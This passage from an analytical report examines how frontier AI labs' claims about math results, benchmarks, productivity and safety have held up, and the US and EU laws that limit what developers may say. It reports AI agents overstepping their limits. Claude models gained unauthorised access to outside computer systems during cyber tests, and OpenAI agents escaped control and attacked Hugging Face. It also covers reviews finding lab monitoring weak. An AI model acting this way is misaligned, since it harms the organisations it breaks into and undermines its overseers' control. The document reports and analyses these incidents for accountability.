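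The charges about conduct concern this second claim. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) contrasts Anthropic's image with what it calls a reckless attempt to build self-improving AI. The center also points out that in February 2026 Anthropic weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for handling dangerous models, by dropping its commitments to pause unilaterally.

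Dropping that promise doesn't prove that Anthropic stopped believing its warnings. A company could sincerely fear advanced AI and still think that pausing alone would let a less careful competitor take the lead, but a company that didn't believe the warnings and only wanted to win would also refuse to pause alone. Keeping the promise even when it hurt its business would have helped outsiders tell which kind of company Anthropic was.

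## How frontier labs' claims have held up when checked

Outsiders can compare a company's claims with the results of later checks, though it is hard to prove what the company believes. The recent mathematical results of frontier labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic have held up best. Their benchmark scores were usually genuine but often came from a model version or test setup that others did not have. Outside reviewers have mostly agreed with Anthropic's safety conclusions but found its evidence too weak to support them.

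Outsiders can check some kinds of claim much more thoroughly than others:

| Kind of claim | How an outsider can check it | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical result | Run the proof through a proof checker | Whether the result is new, and who deserves credit |
| Benchmark score | Test the released model | Whether the test resembles real work |
| Faster coding or research | Time people with and without AI | Whether faster tasks lead to better models |
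| Forecast | Wait for the date | Whether the forecaster had good reasons |
| Safety assurance | Read the company's internal evidence | Problems that the company's own methods missed |
| Withheld discovery | Ask someone whom the company has briefed | Anything the company left out of the briefing |

### Mathematical results

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice-president for science, wrote on social media that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" (Fortune, 2025). Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that tracks the many problems left behind by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found published papers that already contained the solutions. The Decoder explains that "open" on Bloom's site means only that Bloom doesn't know of a solution.

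Weil had exaggerated a statement by his colleague, the mathematician Mark Sellke. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Sellke had written that GPT-5 identified ten problems "listed as open". Weil changed this to "previously unsolved" and added that they had been open for decades. He soon deleted the post. GPT-5 had still been useful in finding papers that a specialist had missed, but finding a published proof is much easier than devising a new one.

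OpenAI was more careful the next time. In May 2026 it announced that AI had disproved something mathematicians had believed for nearly 80 years. *OpenAI claims it solved an 80-year-old math problem* (2026) reports that the company published supporting remarks from several mathematicians, including Bloom, alongside the result.

By the autumn, OpenAI was also publishing proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A proof in Lean spells out every step, and a small program confirms that each one follows from the steps before it, so catching errors in the reasoning doesn't depend on a human referee. People still have to check that the formal statement means what the company says it means.

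OpenAI's September 2026 result concerns a question about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The question is one of the Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. About 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours and found a smooth flow that develops a singularity, a point where the equations stop giving a smooth solution. TVP World reports an important condition, that a smooth external force acts on the fluid.

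The opening of OpenAI's announcement, as reprinted by Human Progress, said that fluid motion can develop a singularity but did not mention the external force used in the proof. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* noted that the published papers made a narrower claim than the announcement, and that OpenAI would not claim the prize. The official problem allows such a force, so the proof does answer it. The proof does not show what happens to a fluid without an external force, which many mathematicians would also like to know.

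The press stretched the result further than OpenAI did. The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* reported that the result would imply, at least in theory, that the laws of physics break down under certain conditions. But the equations treat a fluid as continuous, while real water consists of molecules, so a singularity shows only where the equations stop describing water.

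On October 26, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of another Millennium problem, and the other half was still open in late November. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof that month, according to Dan Kagan-Kans's *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (2026). However, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) report in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the committee found OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work behind the proof.

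The Erdős and Yang–Mills complaints are both about credit for other people's work, which Lean doesn't check. If GPT-5 had copied out the ten old solutions in Lean, they would all have passed. OpenAI had no new proofs in the 2025 Erdős case, but in the 2026 Yang–Mills case it had a major new one with inadequate credits.

### Benchmark scores

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks, so anyone with access to a model can repeat the test. A company can still raise a model's score by choosing which version to test, how much computing power to allow and what software to put around it.

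In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25 percent on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. The previous best score was 2 percent, according to Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark. Epoch AI tested o3 when OpenAI released it to the public in April 2025 and measured about 10 percent.

The gap between OpenAI's and Epoch AI's scores for o3 has innocent explanations. OpenAI had tested an earlier version of the model with more computing power, and Epoch AI used an updated set of problems. OpenAI's original chart also included a lower score close to Epoch AI's later result. But most people remembered the 25 percent, and the model customers received scored less than half that. OpenAI had also paid for the creation of FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems, which Epoch AI did not disclose until the day of the o3 announcement.

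Meta's Llama 4 is a worse case. In April 2025 the company advertised that its Llama 4 Maverick model ranked second on LMArena, a public leaderboard that rates models by having visitors ask two unnamed models a question and vote for the better answer. Meta had entered an "experimental" version tuned for conversation, as it disclosed in its announcement. It released a different version to the public, which ranked 32nd when LMArena added it.

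In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments. ARC Prize, which runs the test, verified the score. But that run used a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, and Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard one, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

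Customers can also adapt the software around a model, so the 100 percent is real evidence of what Astra can do in good conditions. But it is a poor basis for comparing companies. Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent on the standard setup, which puts it ahead of Astra when both are tested the same way.

AI progress has also quickly overtaken earlier exaggerated claims. The best FrontierMath score reached 40.7 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. OpenAI's figure for o3 overstated what the product on sale in April 2025 could do, but it was only months early for AI in general. Concluding from the o3 episode that AI was bad at mathematics would have been a much bigger mistake than believing OpenAI's figure.

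### Productivity

Companies often say how much faster AI makes their own staff, and much of the evidence comes from asking those staff. In 2025 the evaluator METR tested whether people can judge this. It recruited 16 experienced developers to do 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and chose at random which tasks they could use AI for. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent. Afterwards they believed AI had cut their time by 20 percent, but they had taken 19 percent longer on tasks where they could use AI than on tasks where they couldn't.

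This was a small study of early-2025 tools, and METR's later findings are more favourable to AI. In a follow-up reported in February 2026, developers from the original study took about 18 percent less time with AI, though the plausible range ran from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. METR thought its data probably understated the benefit, because some developers left out tasks they no longer wanted to do without AI. The original finding about speed is therefore out of date, but the finding about self-reports may still hold, since nobody has shown that people have become better at judging their own speed.

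Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to estimate how much more research this represented. Eight times the code doesn't mean eight times the research, because coding is only part of a researcher's job and people write extra code when it takes less effort. All of Kwa's models still implied that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output.

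That conclusion depends on a line of code being worth as much as it was before 2025. If AI-written code takes twice as many lines to do the same thing, the eightfold increase is really fourfold. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and that Claude, rather than a second person, checked his mathematics.

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes it in detail. From August to October, Anthropic let METR see internal training data and test scores for unreleased models, and interview researchers. METR did not test the unreleased models itself.

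Most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Their main calculation, which used an index combining many benchmarks, gave 1.9 times the earlier rate. Other reasonable assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. AP (2026) summarised this as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, leaving out the restriction to well-specified tasks.

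Anthropic's own staff gave a much higher number for their personal productivity. In informal polls, they said that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, but even an accurate 12 would be compatible with a doubling overall, because some parts of the work don't speed up. If AI makes a share f of the work 12 times faster and leaves the rest alone, the overall speed-up is

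1 / ((1 − f) + f/12)

If AI made about 55% of the work 12 times faster but did not speed up the rest, such as waiting for training runs and deciding what to try next, the company's overall pace would only double. The actual division of the work is unknown.

Anthropic's public estimate was lower than either figure. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and considered it more likely to be too high than too low, but added that Anthropic's overall speed-up might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

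The difference matters because Anthropic has set itself an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the danger from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed the threshold by then.

### Forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about the prospects for advanced AI, compared about 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own, with what happened. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, did worst, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

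| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of hard programming problems, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Passed in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
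| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium problem | About 2054 (median of more than 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd was more bullish than most forecasters on both tests in the table. He gave AI a 7 percent chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people who expected AI to do so, a forecast the AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

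Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread how test scores rise. If a model's score doubles from 2 to 4 percent and the trend continues, a score of 10 percent will rise to 20 rather than 12.

Epoch AI reviewed a survey of predictions for 2025 and found that the median forecast for the FrontierMath score was 40 percent, compared with an actual score of 40.7 percent. The median forecast for Cybench, a cybersecurity test, was 20 points too low. Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have a large effect on economic output or employment. Overall, they underestimated what models could do more than how quickly the economy would change.

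Todd suggests that anyone who took company leaders' six-month predictions and allowed six to 18 months for them to come true would have done pretty well. That is a better record than the leaders' motives would suggest, and a good reason not to dismiss what they say next. But it is weaker evidence of insight than it seems, because people who always predict rapid progress, like the chief executives the European Commission quoted, will look good whenever it happens.

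The record also depends on which leaders and subjects a reader picks. Elon Musk's 2016 forecast about self-driving Teslas would still have been wrong with an extra 18 months. Todd's 18-month allowance covers mostly software and mathematics, where AI has improved fastest, so it doesn't show that a lab head's prediction about curing diseases or running a factory deserves the same confidence.

### Safety assurances

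A developer that says its model is safe is predicting what the model will do in situations that have not happened yet. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on tests of good behaviour, but a model may have learned in training to do well on them without behaving better elsewhere.

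Outsiders can read the company's argument and judge whether the evidence supports it. METR has done this for Anthropic, starting with *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Several of its later reviews reached a similar conclusion.

In May 2026, METR assessed Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model causing a catastrophe by automating research (METR, 2026). METR agreed, but because of evidence outside Anthropic's report, including its own tests of the model and the absence of any public sign that the model had automated a field. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the report. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff, and METR considered the sample too small and the questions too coarse to show much about the risk. Anthropic had also counted one missing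 answer as a "no".

In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, examined Anthropic's broader claim that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was true, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

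METR agreed with Anthropic's claim because a weak model is fairly safe whatever its aims. Models are improving quickly, though, and that reason weakens as they do. If Anthropic made the same claim about a much more capable model with the same evidence, METR would have little reason to accept it.

The reviewers also had only Anthropic's internal report to go on, and the company had the right to veto or redact their review. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. In November, by contrast, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about the pace of Anthropic's research. The company said this information could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, but readers must now take METR's word for its conclusions. METR's ties to Anthropic, which sceptics had already criticised, make that harder to accept.

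Outside scrutiny can also make a lab's disclosures more accurate. On July 30 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts for such cases. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), also from Anthropic, explains that this search missed some transcripts and that staff noticed the omission only in August, while collecting material for METR. The missed transcripts contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

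Anthropic also backed away from its explanation of such incidents. As the campaigner Nathan Calvin pointed out, the company had told Congress that they were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and not as evidence of misaligned goals. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the letter better. The misconfiguration explains how the models reached the internet, but not, by itself, what they did there.

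### Findings that the labs withhold

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) does not name the algorithms or describe the methods. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

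As with Mythos Preview in April, the public can't check this, because publishing the evidence would help attackers. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has confirmed that the discovery is new and valid and concerns algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The agency, too, saw no immediate threat.

This is strong support, because the agency employs specialists and has no AI model to sell. But the US government had briefed it, and it has not said whether its own staff reproduced the results. The companies' behaviour also fits their claim. Both brought forward their own move to the newer standards to the first half of 2027, which takes work they would have little reason to do for show.

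Cryptography allows a better test than a briefing. An official could encrypt a message or sign a document with the affected algorithm and ask the company to break the protection. If the company succeeded, it would prove the weakness was real without revealing how the attack worked. This test would not suit a weakness that only makes an attack somewhat easier. Nobody has said publicly whether the governments tried it.

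People reacted before they knew what OpenAI and Anthropic had found. According to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026), Bitcoin's price fell sharply even though the *Financial Times* had reported that the research did not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance.

### Which way the errors ran

Labs have overstated some findings and understated others. OpenAI exaggerated what GPT-5 had done with the Erdős problems, and the public versions of o3 and Llama 4 could not match their headline scores. Anthropic reported too few hacking incidents at first and described its research speed-up as modestly as its private estimate allowed.

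These errors all made the company look better. A high test score attracts customers, while a low incident count or a less than twofold speed-up avoids alarm. But these are only a handful of cases, and honest mistakes could produce the same pattern, since staff tend to check unwelcome results more carefully than welcome ones. Anthropic also found and published the fourth incident itself, which a company bent on hiding its failures would not have done. Some flattering claims proved largely true, including Anthropic's account of how well Mythos Preview built exploits.

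These cases can't give us an error rate, because people check disputed claims more often than ordinary ones. Bloom noticed Weil's post because it was about his own website. Few journalists write about it when an evaluator repeats a company's test and gets the same score, so the best-known checks include too many failures. Labs also choose what outsiders see, which may hide other failures, because a claim that nobody can test can't be shown to be false. Anthropic, for example, could decline METR's individual requests for information.

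A fairer count would start with a random sample of the claims labs made over a year. Researchers would decide in advance what counted as a match, then check every claim in the sample and report how many they could not check. Benchmark scores would be the easiest claims to check first, since independent evaluators already test many new models.

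## Legal limits on what frontier developers may say

No single law requires AI companies to describe their models accurately. Whether a false statement is illegal depends on its subject, its audience and whether it is presented as a fact or a forecast. In the United States, the statements that carry the most legal risk are specific claims in a share prospectus and assurances that a dangerous model is under control. Vague praise and honest forecasts carry little risk.

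### California's rule on catastrophic risk

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2025) describes its two rules on "materially false or misleading statements":

- Frontier developers may not make them about the catastrophic risks of their frontier models, or about how they manage those risks.
- Large frontier developers also may not make them about whether they are following their own published safety frameworks.

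Both rules exempt a statement "made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances" (quoted in *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*). The statement must meet both conditions, so the exemption does not protect an executive who sincerely believes a model is safe but has no reasonable grounds for that belief.

A frontier developer is one that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A large frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. *California SB 53* (ETO AGORA, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious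 crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

The rule does not cover most hype. OpenAI's false claim about the Erdős problems, for example, would not break it, because nobody's life depended on the claim. But the rule covers exaggerated danger as well as false reassurance, so a lab that invented a catastrophic risk to attract attention could break it.

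The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. A California Assembly analysis shows that late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exemption. Anthropic supported the bill. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so smaller ones must obey the first rule but face no fine under the Act for breaking it.

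California had not announced any penalty under these rules by early December 2026. In the best-known complaint, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous", according to Fortune (2026). Ambiguous wording helps a company because a vague commitment is hard to violate and the good-faith exemption protects any reasonable reading of it.

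### The case against OpenAI

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, which hosts open models, for roughly two and a half days. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the attack and that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called the gap a mistake.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16 under older laws. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, so a breach of SB 53 could still support a claim under it.

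Much of the case is about OpenAI's public statements that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. Bonta calls those statements misleading, and says OpenAI missed signs of the escape for weeks and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) adds that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The two figures may cover different periods or use different definitions, so the gap doesn't prove deception by itself.

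The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. It would take 400 violations to reach the $1 million that SB 53 allows for a single violation, but a court might find that many if it counted each person misled as a separate violation. The state is also asking for any profits from the alleged violations and for orders changing how OpenAI works. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesman said the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major lab has identified, and that OpenAI has published detailed reports on the problem.

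### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The version signed in December 2025 banned only knowing falsehoods and omissions in documents the Act required, as the National Law Review explains. Amendments signed in March 2026 brought it closer to California's law. The amended Act bars large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their frameworks, with the same exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

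The amendments also cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports. The state will be able to seek up to $1 million for a company's first violation and $3 million for each later one. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two.

The EU's AI Act regulates what a developer tells officials more closely than what it tells the public. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation for the AI Office and publish a summary of their training data. Developers whose models pose systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine a developer under Article 101 for giving it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual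 turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €10 billion in turnover could be fined up to €300 million, hundreds of times California's maximum for one violation.

An exaggerated blog post would not break these duties, though the EU's general consumer law might apply if the post were advertising.

### What investors can sue over

American securities law bans false or misleading statements of material fact in connection with the sale of shares, whether or not the company is publicly traded. Courts distinguish such statements from "puffery", praise so vague that no reasonable investor would rely on it. A company can call its AI "revolutionary" with little risk, but a claim that the AI completes orders without human help needs to be true.

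The recent AI-washing cases have mostly involved statements of the second kind. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, for $225,000 and $175,000. Delphia had said it used machine learning on its clients' data when it did not. In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app that had raised more than $42 million by promising AI that could complete purchases. Prosecutors alleged that the app's automation rate was effectively zero and that workers in the Philippines and elsewhere completed the purchases by hand.

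Investors also bring their own cases. Cornerstone Research, a consulting firm, counted 15 AI-related securities class actions in 2024, up from seven in 2023. Evolv's proposed $15 million settlement is far larger than the two advisers' combined payments to the SEC.

Anthropic was already subject to the fraud rules when it sold shares privately. Its plan to go public added limits on what it could say about the offering. In June 2026, it announced that it had filed confidentially, under a rule for such announcements. The notice gave no price or number of shares and stated that it was not an offer to sell.

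The public filing of October 26 brought stricter liability. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in an offering can sue if the registration statement contained a material falsehood when it took effect, without proving that the company meant to deceive them. The SEC does not check every claim in advance, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states on its cover that no regulator has ruled on its accuracy.

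Listing a danger in a prospectus can protect a company, because investors will struggle to claim later that it hid the danger. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's S-1 filing says its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But a company can still mislead investors by describing something that has already happened as a mere possibility. In 2023 a federal appeals court let Facebook's shareholders sue on this ground, because Facebook had warned that outsiders might misuse people's data without saying that Cambridge Analytica already had. An AI company that warns that its agents "could" attack other organisations, after they have done so, might face the same argument.

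### The FTC's inquiries

The FTC can treat a false safety promise as deception, just as it can an exaggerated product claim. On October 14, 2026, it sent civil subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that each subpoena is more than 50 pages long and requests marketing materials as well as records of incidents and safeguards. FTC staff could use these documents to compare what a company told its customers with what that company knew.

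On October 26, the day Anthropic made its filing public, the FTC demanded testimony from its executives. People at other AI companies also received such demands, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). Anthropic told investors that the inquiry could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models. A subpoena only gathers evidence, and the agency has not publicly accused either company of deception.

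States have also used consumer law against OpenAI. Boone counted at least eight states that had sued over harm from its chatbot before California sued over the hack. Florida's suit, filed in June, names Sam Altman personally and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026).

The FTC is also considering a broader theory of deception. On July 1 it issued its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The FTC's reasoning, as the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit (2026) explains it, is that AI companies have spent years implying that their products give the best answer they can, so a company that secretly steers a model away from a correct answer may be deceiving its users. Under the proposed statement, this would apply even if the company were trying to comply with a state law, such as Colorado's AI Act. The company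 might avoid the problem by telling users truthfully what the model is meant to do.

The FTC's proposal would turn a general impression created by marketing into an enforceable promise, whereas investors usually can't sue over vague praise. But it would do little about hype, because a lab could comply fully and still overstate its model's abilities. Inside Privacy (2026) notes that the FTC's earlier AI work mostly concerned claims about what products could do, while this proposal is about changing a model's answers. The FTC is particularly concerned about companies that change answers for undisclosed ideological reasons.

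### One sentence in four places

Suppose a large American lab states, "Our model can break into most companies' networks without human help," but its only evidence is a set of simulated attacks on networks that nobody was defending. The claim goes well beyond what the lab knows.

| Where the sentence appears | Main rule | Does intent matter? | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blog post promoting the model | FTC Act and state consumer laws | No | FTC and state attorneys general |
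| Safety report | SB 53 | Yes, reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt | California's attorney general |
| Share prospectus | Section 11 of the Securities Act | Not for the company's liability | People who bought the shares |
| Testimony to Congress | Federal laws on false statements and perjury | Yes, the witness must know it is false | Justice Department |

The FTC's substantiation rule would require the lab to have adequate evidence before making the claim in the blog post. Tests on undefended networks would probably not be enough. The FTC would have more trouble acting if the post were a general essay about AI that promoted no product, because its power covers commercial practices.

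SB 53 applies to statements anywhere, so it could cover the blog post as well as the safety report. California would have to show that the statement concerned a catastrophic risk, and a model that can break into an ordinary company's network doesn't necessarily threaten $1 billion in damage. The law would apply more naturally to the opposite falsehood, that a highly capable model could not carry out such attacks.

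Buyers who sued a lab over a claim in its prospectus would have to show that the claim was false and important to investors. The lab couldn't defend itself by saying that its engineers believed the claim.

A witness who lies to a congressional committee can go to prison for up to five years, but prosecutors must prove that the witness knew the statement was false. The Supreme Court held in 1973 that perjury law doesn't cover answers that are literally true but misleading, although consumer law does cover such statements. Lawmakers therefore have less legal protection against careless exaggeration than people buying shares or software, even though they may write laws based on what they hear.

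### Why forecasts are harder to punish

If a lab changed "can" to "will soon be able to" in a capability claim, most of the legal risk would disappear, since nobody can test a forecast in advance. In California, Tesla lost the defence that it was making a forecast, partly because it had described a future ability in the present tense.

The law does place some limits on forecasts. In *Omnicare*, a 2015 case about registration statements, the Supreme Court held that an opinion can mislead investors if the speaker doesn't believe it or leaves out facts that undermine its apparent basis. A lab that predicted a breakthrough while hiding contrary test results could therefore be liable. Congress has given public companies a safe harbour for forecasts that come with meaningful warnings, but this protection doesn't cover initial public offerings. Anthropic's forecasts have had more protection since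 it went public than in its prospectus.

Other laws restrain forecasts much less than securities law does. The executives whose predictions the European Commission quoted would have faced little risk under consumer law if those predictions had proved wrong. Britain's rules on reserved words bar carmakers from promising drivers future self-driving, but no comparable rule covers promises of human-level AI.

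SB 53 is a partial exception, because any statement about risk is also a prediction. Anthropic said in its August report that the risk from misaligned models was low. METR agreed but found the evidence far from adequate. METR's agreement would help Anthropic show that the statement was reasonable.

There is good reason not to punish honest forecasts that turn out to be wrong. Most forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress, and governments need to hear what developers expect. Punishment would discourage companies from telling them. A narrower rule could require companies to publish the evidence behind any forecast they give to lawmakers or investors, so that others could judge the reasoning before the predicted date.

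### Whether the rules discourage disclosure

A company can avoid making a misleading statement by saying nothing. Commenters on *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* debated this problem. One thought developers already had reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. Another defended the penalty for false statements, provided the law also makes developers say enough about the risk.

Two of the November lawsuits show why a lab's lawyers might advise silence. Four non-profits sued five AI companies to stop the development of frontier models, and Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on the companies' own warnings. It cites Dario Amodei's estimate of about a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly", and says the defendants "are not wrong". Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's warnings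 about AI-powered cyberattacks, which go back nearly a decade, as evidence that the company could have foreseen the attack on Hugging Face. Both complaints use the warnings to argue that the companies knew the danger and went ahead, though neither case punishes a company for the warning itself.

Anthropic's prospectus may show some legal caution. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that the prospectus mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down the danger compared with the company's other statements. Fear of lawsuits is one explanation, but a company also has a simpler reason to sound reassuring when it is selling shares.

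SB 53's good-faith exemption reduces the problem for honest mistakes. Anthropic at first missed one of its models' hacking incidents, then found and published it. A company that does this should have a good defence if its original search was reasonable. The exemption does not help a company that fears its disclosures will be used as evidence in another kind of case.

Mandatory reporting addresses companies' silence more directly. Under SB 53, large developers must regularly send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Late amendments made those summaries confidential, so the public can't read them. The amendments also limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, so companies need not report some near misses. In October 2026 the Trump administration announced that all AI companies must report incidents immediately, Curi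 notes.

A reporting duty works only if somebody can tell when a report is missing. Employees may know about incidents their company left out of its reports, and SB 53 protects those who tell the attorney general about violations or serious dangers. Late amendments removed that protection for contractors.
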